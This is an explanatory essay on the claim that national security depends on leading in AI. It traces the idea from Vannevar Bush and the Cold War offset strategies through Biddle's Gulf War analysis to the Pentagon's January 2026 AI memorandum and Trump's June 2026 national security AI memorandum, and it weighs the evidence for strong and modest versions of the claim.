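# Does national security depend on leading in AI? How governments link AI capability to defence, and how the link is contested

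## What does it mean to say that national security depends on leading in AI?

The claim that national security depends on leading in artificial intelligence (AI) means that a country is safer when it is ahead of its rivals in AI and in danger when it falls behind. This is official policy in the United States. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, issued in July 2025, opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI and promising that winning it will bring national security and prosperity. China's leaders also connect AI with military strength.

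The claim that national security depends on leading in AI combines several claims about firms, armies, how fast rivals catch up and how they respond. A person can reasonably believe some of these and doubt the rest.

### What the technology is, and who builds it

Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft a contract, write software or sort through intercepted messages. Many developers keep a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) on their own machines and sell access, while others publish them. Anyone with the hardware, including a foreign army, can then run and alter such an open-weight model. The Trump administration nonetheless wants more American open-weight models, partly because many governments and companies hold data too sensitive to send to an outside vendor. *Noteworthy* (2025)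 is an annotated edition of the Action Plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In it, the researcher Caleb Withers remarked that Chinese open-weight models were by then ahead of American ones in both capability and use.

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, as do aircraft engines and nuclear power. Calling it a general-purpose technology is a stronger claim. Such a technology, like electricity, spreads through many industries and brings its benefits only as they reorganise around it. In *Engines of Power*, the political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021) took three tests for this from economists. The technology must have a lot of room for improvement. It must be pervasive, with many kinds of use as well as many users. Screws fail this test because every industry uses them, but only to fasten things. Finally,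 the technology's benefits must depend on changes in the technologies and routines around it. Ding and Dafoe illustrate this last test with factory electrification. Owners who only swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy; the large gains came once they had rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Industry got its first dynamos in the 1870s, but their full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s.

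The difference matters in practice for armed forces because a navy can create a submarine force by buying submarines and training crews, whereas a dynamo alone gives an army little new capability. Ding and Dafoe describe how electricity entered warfare piecemeal over decades, through searchlights, the central firing of naval guns, the telegraph and radio interception. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but could not exploit electricity as fully as Britain did, because it had so little civilian electrical industry.

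AI also differs from earlier military technology in who pays for it. For decades the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) set the direction of research worldwide because it spent so much. In 1960 the United States accounted for 69% of the world's research and development, and its defence-related work alone for 36%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape and Implications for the Department of Defense* (2018). By contrast, companies produced over 90% of the notable frontier AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Stanford HAI also put US government contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion in total from 2013 to 2024. American private investment in AI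 was fourteen times that in 2025 alone, at $285.9 billion.

The companies build mainly for civilian customers, and the armed forces buy what those customers buy. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered its officials to arrange with vendors for the forces to get the newest models within 30 days of public release. That schedule is fast for a military bureaucracy, but it still allows the most heavily funded armed forces in the world to get a new model up to a month after the public does.

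### Three ways of being ahead

Technological leadership means being ahead of rivals in inventing, producing or adopting a technology. In AI, inventing means developing new methods and the best models, producing means making the chips and running the data centres that supply AI in quantity, and adopting means getting it into routine use. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) divides the field in much the same way, with separate indices for where breakthroughs happen, where the capacity to scale exists and where people use AI.

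The same country need not come first in all of these. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models released by the United States in 2025, 30 by China and 5 by South Korea. But China leads on some other measures of invention. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), it has the most publications, citations and patents, although American patents have higher impact. For use, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United States 21st, with 31.3% of people aged 15 to 64 having used a generative AI product during the quarter. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1% and Singapore second with 63.4%. China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots, according to Stanford HAI's latest figure.

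Microsoft's ranking is a rough measure of AI adoption. It rests on the company's own usage data, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and internet access, and it counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who works with one all day. It also doesn't measure military use, and nobody concludes from it that the Emirates are the leading military power in AI. The adoption that matters for defence is routine use by armed forces, with the training, data and organisation this requires. A country needs this kind of adoption to gain a military advantage, meaning a better chance of deterring or winning a conflict because of what its forces have in use, not what its firms could build for them.

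### Five links

Official statements tend to cover all this ground in one stride. In its White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), the Trump administration repeated a line from its National Security Strategy of the previous year: over the long run, American preeminence in the economy and in technology is "the surest way to deter and prevent" a major war. The line begins with preeminence and ends with peace. To get from one to the other in the case of AI, all of the following have to be true:

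1. The country's firms lead in AI.
2. Its armed forces can obtain and adopt what those firms build.
3. Adoption makes the forces more effective.
4. The lead lasts long enough to matter.
5. Pursuing the lead leaves the country safer once rivals have responded.

Any of these can hold while the next one fails. American firms can lead the world in AI while American forces make little use of their products. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has stressed that the department has historically under-deployed AI. A firm may also refuse to sell to the military, or sell on conditions that the generals dislike.

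Armed forces that adopt AI widely may still fight no better, for the same reason that a factory gained little from putting a new motor on an old drive shaft. It is hard to check in peacetime whether they would fight better. A factory's output can be counted, but Ding and Dafoe concede that the results of innovation are much harder to measure in armed forces than in a civilian economy.

Scholars disagree about how long a lead in AI lasts. A lead is usually measured by the capability lag, which is how many months earlier the leader had a model as good as the follower's current best. Daniel Drezner has argued that laggards catch up quickly in general-purpose technologies, because private firms dominate them and fixed costs are low. In 2018 Michael Horowitz described a similar possible future for AI, in which commercial algorithms close to military ones spread to armed forces around the world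 and narrow the gap between them. He added that the cost of computing might exclude all but the richest states, a concern that is stronger now that private investment has reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Ding and Dafoe respond to both by distinguishing acquiring a technology from absorbing it. A military can acquire a model quickly, as it could once acquire a dynamo, and then need decades and a strong civilian industry to absorb it. If they are right, a country could trail the leader by a few months in its models but by much longer in what its forces can do.

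Even a lasting and useful lead might not make the leader safer. Steps that one state takes to protect itself can make others feel less safe and respond in kind, which scholars call the security dilemma. The White House partly concedes the point. Its 2026 strategy warns against contests that favour the adversary and end up "expending resources without improving U.S. security". It also supports mutual restraint in some areas, citing the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space. But it lists AI among the fields in which the United States should seek an advantage.

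The conclusion depends on all five links, so moderate confidence in each one does not justify much confidence in the conclusion. If each link had an 80% chance of holding and the links were independent, the chance that all five held would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This figure is only an illustration, and the links are surely not independent. For instance, an open commercial market probably helps firms pull ahead and also helps rivals copy them.

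A general-purpose technology can also strengthen a military indirectly, by raising productivity across industry. A more productive economy can produce more and better weapons even if its armed forces never use the technology. Ding and Dafoe cite research by Michael Beckley, who found that economic productivity and military effectiveness were correlated across hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987. This indirect benefit depends less on how many frontier models a country releases than on how far AI spreads through its civilian economy, and the United States looks weaker in that respect.

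### The strong claim and the modest one

People who say that security depends on leading in AI may be making a strong claim, that whoever leads will dominate, or a more modest one, that falling far behind is dangerous.

The Trump administration makes the strong claim. Its Action Plan, in the text that CNAS reprinted, says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". Trump's preface, quoted by Computer Weekly, calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The administration also makes the modest claim in its 2026 strategy, which justifies leading in technologies whose military significance is still uncertain, including AI, as a way to avoid being caught by surprise. Jeffrey Ding rejects the framing of a race to invent. In his book *Technology and the Rise of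 Great Powers*, he argues that countries rose by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, regardless of who invented them.

Ding disputes an established theory in international relations. As Drezner summarises it, great powers have historically become hegemons through a near-monopoly on innovation in a few leading industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* contrasts this summary with Ding's account, in which a country with the best laboratories could still lose to one that retrained its engineers faster.

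The strong claim depends on all five links in the chain, and on a demanding version of the fourth, in which the lead is long and wide enough to settle contests between great powers. At the extreme it becomes a claim about decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. The modest claim requires that AI make a real difference to forces that have adopted it, and that catching up from far behind be slow. The country's own firms need not lead, so on this view a country could be safe if it were a close second, bought AI from an ally or ran someone else's open-weight model. Evidence that backward armies lose wars supports the modest claim but not the strong one.

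The two claims are easily confused in debate. In March 2026 the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* recorded an argument between two teams of students at Harvard over whether current American policy is enough to protect the country. The team defending the policy held that the most dangerous risk was technological inferiority and that the best deterrent was to move first. The first point is the modest claim. The second is close to the strong claim, and it doesn't follow from the first without a separate argument. Their opponents replied that winning the race is not a strategy. Participants also objected that the policy assumes technological leadership automatically becomes military advantage, which skips the second and third links.

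Which claim officials believe affects how much risk they will take to save time. The Department of War told its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. That judgement may be sound if the leading country gains all the advantage. If the danger lies only in falling far behind, the case for skipping a few weeks of testing is much weaker, because so short a delay would do little harm. The strong claim also makes diplomacy harder. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS pointed out that the US government wants its allies to build on American AI while announcing that it means to dominate the field, when foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies.

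## Where did the belief that better technology brings security come from?

The belief took hold in the Second World War, when American scientists gave the armed forces better radar, shells that detonated when they came near a target and finally the atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, organised much of this work through contracts with universities and companies. In July 1945 he sent President Truman a report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, urging the government to keep paying for research in peacetime. Bush warned that the United States couldn't count on its allies to hold off the enemy again while Americans caught up. He also argued that research would improve health and create jobs. In 1950 Congress created the National Science Foundation, roughly as he had proposed.

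The Second World War is mixed evidence for this belief. Germany fielded the first ballistic missile and the first operational jet fighter, but lost to countries with more fuel, factories and soldiers. Radar helped Britain in 1940 largely because Fighter Command had connected it to ground spotters, radio interceptors and control rooms that directed the squadrons. A Pentagon official called this network an "astounding technological-organizational construct" in a speech marking 25 years since the Gulf War, published by the U.S. Department of War as *Mitchell Institute 25 Year Desert Storm Anniversary*.

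In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The same kind of rocket could carry a warhead to America, and many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind. Claims of a "missile gap" soon made this fear worse. In February 1958 the Eisenhower administration founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) so that no rival would surprise the country like that again. That purpose fits the modest claim, that falling behind is dangerous. Sputnik is poor evidence for the strong claim, because the United States still had far more nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's early lead in space did not bring it military dominance.

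### Offsetting Soviet numbers

An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an opponent's larger forces. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its main allies in Western Europe, according to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a study from the research institute RAND. Eisenhower thought that matching those forces would cripple the American economy, so he relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation instead.

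Nuclear weapons also solved the problem of inaccurate bombing. In 1944 about half the bombs that the US Eighth Air Force dropped landed more than 3,500 feet from their targets. A nuclear explosion is so large that a miss hardly matters. The other solution was to guide the weapon to its target, but the electronics for that took another generation to mature.

The US nuclear lead didn't last. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and as its arsenal grew, the American threat to answer a minor attack with nuclear war became harder to believe. The US Army reorganised its divisions to fight on an atomic battlefield, then abandoned the design by the early 1960s, partly because its doctrine relied on technologies that nobody had yet fielded. Kennedy wanted more military options than massive nuclear retaliation. Gentile and colleagues argue that this new flexibility let the United States take its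 first incremental steps into Vietnam.

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons and still had the larger army. William Perry, who ran Pentagon research under President Carter and later became defence secretary, recalled that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armoured personnel carriers as NATO. NATO could not match this, so Perry (1997), in *Perry on Precision Strike*, described the offset strategy as a necessity and "no great leap of brilliance". It combined precision weapons, stealth aircraft to deliver them, and reconnaissance systems to find the targets. Under the new doctrine that accompanied these systems, NATO planned to strike the second wave of a Soviet attack deep behind the front, before it could join the battle.

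DARPA tested the idea in a project called Assault Breaker, which combined an airborne radar, a ground station that processed its data, and missiles that scattered anti-tank bomblets. The project cost a little over $200 million. Some of the final trials went wrong, but in the last one the bomblets hit all five stationary tanks. Soviet officers took the project very seriously. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, said that such systems could do damage comparable to that of low-yield nuclear weapons.

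Soviet theorists had been writing about a "military-technical revolution" for years before American strategists, led by Andrew Marshall of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, took up the idea. It became known as the revolution in military affairs. The idea is that new technology, together with new doctrine and organisation, sometimes changes warfare so much that armies that fail to adapt become obsolete.

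The U.S. Department of War speech credits the offset with contributing "in no small way" to the end of the Cold War, because Soviet planners could no longer trust their old plans and could hardly afford new ones. Perry said he was thankful that nobody ever tested the offset. The absence of a Warsaw Pact attack in the 1980s can't show that the new weapons prevented one, since the Pact hadn't attacked in the 1950s or 1960s either. Ogarkov's alarm is better evidence, because deterrence depends on what the opponent believes, but he also wanted more money for advanced weapons and so had reason to stress the threat.

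### The Gulf War as proof

The weapons were tested in Iraq in early 1991, when an American-led coalition of 795,000 troops drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in six weeks. The coalition lost 240 people to enemy action, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory was more than ten times as high. Even the best published prewar forecast overestimated casualties by a factor of three, and most were wrong by a factor of more than ten.

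The usual explanation for the coalition's victory over Iraq is technology. On this account, stealth aircraft and guided bombs gave the coalition control of the air, and six weeks of bombing wrecked the Iraqi army before ground troops had to fight it. *The Mystique of U.S. Air Power*, a 1990s essay, quotes the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, as saying the war had shown the possibilities of a "military-technological revolution in warfare". Perry gives the most careful version of the argument. He points out that the coalition faced an enemy of roughly equal numbers with mostly Soviet equipment, the kind the offset's designers had built their weapons to beat. Technology meant to cancel out a disadvantage now allowed the United States to win quickly and with few casualties, and Perry renamed the policy "force dominance". When congressional auditors objected that the coalition had dropped far more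 unguided bombs than guided ones, and at lower cost, he replied that the measure should be targets destroyed.

The defence analyst Stephen Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argued that this reading doesn't fit the ground war. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and many of them fought back. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had lost less than 24% of its tanks. Better American tanks can't explain the low losses either, because the US Marines, most of them in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in California, units with the newest American equipment regularly lost mock battles to a highly skilled opponent using simulated Soviet-made tanks.

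Biddle argued that technology and unequal skill multiplied each other's effects. He tested this explanation on the battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, three American cavalry troops ran into a Republican Guard brigade and destroyed it. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle. Researchers surveyed the battlefield, interviewed the participants and built a minute-by-minute computer simulation of the battle, which analysts could rerun with one feature changed.

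The analysts could correct two Iraqi mistakes in the simulation. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which revealed each position and gave no protection because American shells went straight through the sand. Their outposts had also failed to warn the main force, and many crews were outside their tanks when the attack began because they had learned during weeks of bombing to shelter elsewhere. On the American side, the analysts could remove control of the air or the thermal sights that let crews see through the sandstorm. They could also string out the attacking formation, as a poorly trained unit might.

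| Case | Thermal sights | Control of the air | Iraqi tanks dug in | Iraqis warned | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, as fought | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost 50 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | About 2 |
| D | No | Yes | No | Yes | 39 |
| E | No | Yes | No | No | 16 |
| F | No | No | No | No | 40 |
| G, attackers strung out | Yes | Yes | No | No | More than 25 |

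Correcting either Iraqi mistake on its own hardly changed the result. Correcting both raised American losses to more than 70% of the force and cut Iraqi losses from 86 vehicles to about 30. A properly dug-in tank stays below ground until its commander sees a target, so thermal sights can't find it at long range and the fight takes place up close. But with such weapons, an attacker can still win by exploiting just one of the mistakes.

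Technology mattered a great deal in these runs. Without thermal sights and control of the air, the Americans lost 40 vehicles even against an enemy making both mistakes. Biddle concluded that advanced weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but make little difference between two skilled ones. He therefore warned against cutting training to pay for new equipment.

Case A is less reliable than it looks. As Biddle says in a note, the software gave every crew American levels of skill unless the analysts programmed a mistake, so the case describes a nearly flawless Iraqi army, with good gunnery and coordination as well as better dug-in positions. He adds that the US Army's own simulations of an improved defence produced results much closer to his cases with one mistake left in, because its analysts assumed a simpler kind of dug-in position. The study's largest number therefore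 depends heavily on the type of position assumed.

Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, answered several scholars who had attacked his argument. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that he had generalised from one short engagement, and credited the coalition's better awareness of the situation for the outcome. Biddle replied that the simulations of that engagement filled only about eight of his forty pages, after a long analysis of the rest of the war. Thomas Keaney defended the importance of air power. Daryl Press argued that better technology and better skill were each enough to produce a rout, so neither was necessary. He pointed to Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired at close range and still failed to stop the American M1s. Biddle answered that at least 76 Iraqi tanks had scored no more than about eleven hits there, yet four M1s were lost.

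Biddle and Press were partly answering different questions. Biddle wanted to explain an unprecedentedly low loss rate, while Press asked why the war was so one-sided. For a government deciding how much its security depends on technology, winning easily may matter more than winning with record low losses, and Press's argument has merit on that point. Press (2001) later concluded in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* that air power was also "neither sufficient nor necessary", and gave more credit to the training and equipment of American and British ground troops.

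In his reply, Biddle suspected that the result would have been much the same if the Iraqis had had American equipment and used it as badly as they used their own. He added that gross inferiority would have been disabling, but that the coalition hadn't needed a technological lead. If he is right, the best-known evidence for the strong claim supports the modest one instead, that an army needs modern weapons and the skill to use them, and that whether its rival has them too matters less. The anniversary speech partly supports this view. Its speaker was confident that the coalition would have won regardless, and listed the volunteer force, realistic training and new doctrine along with the guided weapons.

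The belief spread despite these qualifications. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* describes how Americans came to see the Bosnian and Kosovo campaigns of the 1990s as victories for air power, although large local armies were also fighting on the ground. They did not see the 1993 disaster in Mogadishu mainly as a sign of technology's limits. China's armed forces also studied the Gulf War closely. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) lists lessons they drew about electronic warfare, air attack and logistics, and notes that superior training is not among them.

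### Vietnam and Afghanistan

The United States had a large technological lead in both of its longest wars of the period but did not achieve its aims in either. In Vietnam it had helicopters, heavy bombers and a network of electronic sensors along the enemy's supply routes. In 1972 its aircraft dropped about 10,000 guided munitions. Laser-guided bombs brought down bridges that had survived years of ordinary bombing, and air power helped South Vietnam stop a conventional invasion that spring.

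But America's technological lead couldn't make North Vietnam give up. For most of the war, its forces and their southern allies fought in small units, needed few supplies and could avoid battle when their losses grew too high. The Soviet Union and China supplied them, so they didn't have to match American industry, and the air defences around Hanoi were among the most modern in the world. American combat troops left in 1973 and Saigon fell in 1975.

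In late 2001, small American teams in Afghanistan directed precision air strikes while Afghan allies fought on the ground, and together they drove the Taliban from power in about two months. The United States then spent nearly twenty years trying to build a state that could survive without it. The Taliban, who had no air force and little advanced equipment, retook Kabul in August 2021, before the last American troops had left.

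In both wars the lead let American forces destroy almost anything they could find, at relatively little risk to those doing the bombing. It helped much less with telling fighters from villagers, and it couldn't win an allied government the loyalty of its people. A defender of the belief can fairly reply that the offsets were meant to deter the Soviet army, and that losing to insurgents is weak evidence about deterring a great power. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, takes roughly this view, arguing that the United States kept its dominance in conventional warfare while struggling with counterinsurgency. But "security" in official statements covers more than conventional warfare, and about 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam alone.

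The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq also affected America's technological lead by taking up money and attention. In 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, cancelled Future Combat Systems, a huge Army modernisation programme that grew out of the ideas of the 1990s. Meanwhile, as Gentile and colleagues recount, China and Russia built long-range missiles and air defences that made it much harder for American forces to get near either country.

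### Japanese chips and the commercial turn

For most of the Cold War, the Pentagon worried about leading in military technology, such as missiles and radar. That changed in the 1980s, when Japanese companies overtook American ones in world semiconductor sales, around 1986, and made most of the world's memory chips. In 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, explained why this was a military problem. American forces relied on superior technology to beat larger armies, and that technology depended on electronics that needed the best chips. Staying ahead in chips required making them in large volumes, which only commercial customers bought. If American firms lost the consumer market, the armed forces would depend on foreigners for their most important components.

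The present argument about AI begins with the idea that a country's security depends on its commercial firms being ahead. That idea dates from a dispute between the United States and its ally Japan. American officials acted on it when they opposed the sale of Fairchild, a pioneering American chip maker, to the Japanese company Fujitsu, even though Fairchild already belonged to a French-controlled firm. The Pentagon also paid about half the costs of Sematech, a research consortium of American chip companies.

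The danger passed sooner than the task force had feared. Strength in microprocessors and South Korean competition in memory chips helped American firms regain first place in world sales by 1993. How much Sematech contributed remains disputed. The United States fought the Gulf War in the middle of its years in second place, with no visible military harm from the lost lead. But the weapons used in 1991 contained chips from years earlier, and a longer decline might have done harm. The advisers had shown that the Pentagon depended on commercial chip making, but not that American companies had to be first or that relying on an allied supplier was a serious danger.

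The Pentagon also concluded that it could no longer afford to have its own versions of everything. As defence secretary in 1994, Perry told the services to use commercial standards instead of special military ones wherever they could. He explained in his 1997 speech that the department had once generated the advanced technology it needed, but much of it now came from the commercial market. The task, he said, was to use that market's products to achieve military dominance.

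### AI enters the story

By 2014 Pentagon leaders feared that the US was losing the advantage it had shown in the Gulf War. That November the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a Defense Innovation Initiative and compared it with the efforts of the 1950s and 1970s, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative* reported. He named technologies including robotics, autonomous systems and big data. His deputy, Robert Work, led the programme, which became known as the Third Offset, and centred it on AI and autonomy. In *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Work later described the hoped-for result as "algorithmic warfare", in which people and machines would fight together in networks.

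The problem had changed since Perry's day. Planners now worried about Chinese and Russian missiles and air defences, which were largely guided weapons and sensor networks of the kind the United States had pioneered. CNA's *AI and Autonomy Opportunities and Challenges* notes that the Pentagon had paid for most of the technology behind the first two offsets. But Hagel admitted that the department did not dominate the technologies it now wanted, according to The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014), and he promised to look for ideas in businesses and universities. Many Silicon Valley firms weren't particularly interested in selling to the armed forces.

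Work's team used the name "Third Offset" to present its plan as the latest in a series of American successes. Nobody in Eisenhower's government spoke of a "First Offset", and only a few officials in the 1970s used the word "offset" for their own policy. Stephanie O'Sullivan, then a senior intelligence official, told the RAND historians that Work wanted to inspire people and that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped him do it. Including Vietnam, or the years when the nuclear threat lost its credibility, would have made the series less inspiring.

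Some readers of the plan doubted that AI belonged in the series. Hasik (2018) wrote in *Beyond the Third Offset* that it was not obvious what AI and autonomy would offset, and that the United States might not be able to keep an advantage in these fields. Gentile and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether the programme had offset any Chinese or Russian strength. They still judged it a partial success because the 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted many of its ideas, including the view of China and Russia as rivals that the United States had to outcompete.

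## What has the United States built on this claim?

President Trump's administration has turned the belief in technological leadership into orders with deadlines. The Action Plan of July 2025 mostly concerned the first link in the chain, the lead of American companies. A Pentagon memorandum from January 2026, a presidential memorandum from June 2026 and a science and technology strategy from August 2026 largely take that lead for granted. Most of the orders in these three documents concern the second link, getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use what the companies build.

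### The Pentagon's order to move faster

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent senior commanders and officials a six-page memorandum telling them to build an "AI-first" force. He called military AI a race and listed America's advantages: computing power, inventive AI companies, entrepreneurs, capital markets and two decades of data from combat and intelligence operations, which is the only one of the five that belongs to the government.

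Hegseth then launched seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Each has a single leader who reports progress every month, and its intended users were to first demonstrate it within six months. The Department of War described the projects as follows.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology firms compete to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
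| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better simulations, so that forces stay ahead of opponents who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Moving deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" |
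| GenAI.mil | Administration | Giving three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading American models |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | A standard method for building AI agents that do office work |

These projects carry very different risks. If an office agent misfiles an expense claim, someone can correct it later, but an error in Agent Network could kill people. Hegseth set the same pace for both. Project Grant's description is so vague that it's hard to say what would count as success.

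He also made fast updates a primary criterion for buying models, so a vendor that can't deliver a new model within 30 days of its public release may lose the contract. His reason was that models improve too quickly for the department to use ones that are months or years old. The 30-day rule can keep American forces from falling behind the market, which serves the modest claim, but it can't put them ahead of the market, where foreign customers can often buy the same models. Frequent updates also require frequent testing, because a new model can fail at tasks the old one did well.

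A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes rules on testing, certification, contracting, hiring and data sharing, and he told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Many of the Pentagon's safeguards on AI are its own policies, including its directive on autonomous weapons, which the board seems able to waive. Congress would have to write a safeguard into law to put it beyond the board's reach.

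Hegseth gave the department 180 days, until early July, to start putting the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He didn't want companies' usage policies to stop the forces from using AI in ways the law allows. The argument for this is that a government answerable to voters and courts should decide how the country fights. But few American laws deal specifically with military AI, so government lawyers decide much of what "lawful" means. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits, and a long dispute with the Pentagon followed.

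In the memorandum's most quoted sentence, Hegseth told staff to accept that the risks of slowness "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". There is a reasonable case for this, because delay causes harm that doesn't appear in accident reports, and a model doesn't have to be perfectly aligned to sort maintenance records. But Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk. He asked for monthly figures on how fast each project deploys its systems but not for a count of what goes wrong, so the department will learn much more about delays than about the problems imperfect alignment causes.

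The memorandum's approach to adoption is more thoughtful than its slogans suggest. Hegseth wrote that adding AI to existing routines isn't enough, and that the department must redesign them as if AI had existed when they began. Ding and Dafoe drew much the same lesson from factories' adoption of electric motors. Hegseth also told each service to appoint someone to develop new ways of fighting alongside the new tools, and threatened the budgets of exercises that make no serious use of AI. But factories took decades to reorganise, and he wanted demonstrations in six months. He also tied future funding to measures of usage and effect on missions. Usage is much easier to count, and staff can raise it by logging in more often.

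### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies and other security bodies. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported a growing view inside the White House that these agencies were moving too slowly. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", a nearly unqualified version of the strong claim.

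The policy has four "pillars". Under *adoption*, agencies must identify missions where AI would help and give their staff the best frontier models without delay. Under *adaptation*, they must use commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and customise models or build them in-house only when security or the mission requires it. Under *assurance*, they must test their systems and make sure no company can switch them off or alter them without permission. Under *accountability*, they may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for obeying these limits.

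The assurance pillar is in tension with Hegseth's sentence about alignment. Trump requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. In January the Pentagon told its staff to tolerate some misalignment for the sake of speed, and in June Trump told them to buy only systems "designed to be" steerable. Officials can cite the June text to delay a system for more tests or the January text to field it.

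Trump attached deadlines to most of the orders. By 3 September, 90 days after he signed, officials owed him:

- a revised directive on autonomous weapons;
- a policy for governing AI in national security systems;
- a classified annex;
- a plan for computing facilities, including a test range for AI.

By 3 October they had to speed up purchasing, arrange to help willing companies protect their models from theft, set up exchanges of data and models between agencies, and produce a training curriculum and standard test methods. They also had to start forming a reserve of outside AI experts the government could call on. The memorandum includes an order to collect more intelligence on foreign AI. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

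The memorandum replaced one that President Biden had signed in October 2024. Biden also wanted the United States to lead in AI and told agencies to adopt it faster. But a companion framework prohibited some uses, such as removing human control over a decision to use nuclear weapons, and required extra checks on others that could harm people's rights or safety. Trump revoked Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which would naturally include the framework.

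Observers disagreed about how large the change was. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz. Horowitz, who had worked on policy for emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, found "more continuity than change". Experts from both parties had long argued that human commanders should stay responsible, and Biden's memorandum included the same principle. He also thought it sensible to update the directive on autonomous weapons, which people already expected. He mainly doubted whether anyone would trust this White House to apply the rules, because it had recognised so few limits on presidential power.

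Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), saw a larger change in who tests AI models. Biden's framework had sent frontier models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, for voluntary testing. Under Trump, the security agencies test the systems themselves and write the standards into their contracts. Nguyen approved of this combination of speed and safeguards, provided that the agencies develop ways to verify what they buy and Congress turns the main rules into law.

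Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from governance first to speed first. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes almost the opposite. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the first compares Trump with Biden, while the second compares Trump with his own hands-off policy of 2025. Klare's evidence includes the new testing requirements and an executive order of 2 June, which lets the NSA decide which new models are powerful enough for the government to review before release. Developers submit their models voluntarily, so the order is a modest restraint.

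Judging by the text alone, Horowitz is mostly right. Both presidents wanted faster adoption, commanders who answer for the results, and American leadership. The clearest break is the loss of Biden's list of prohibited uses, and how much that matters depends on what the new governance policy and the classified annex contain.

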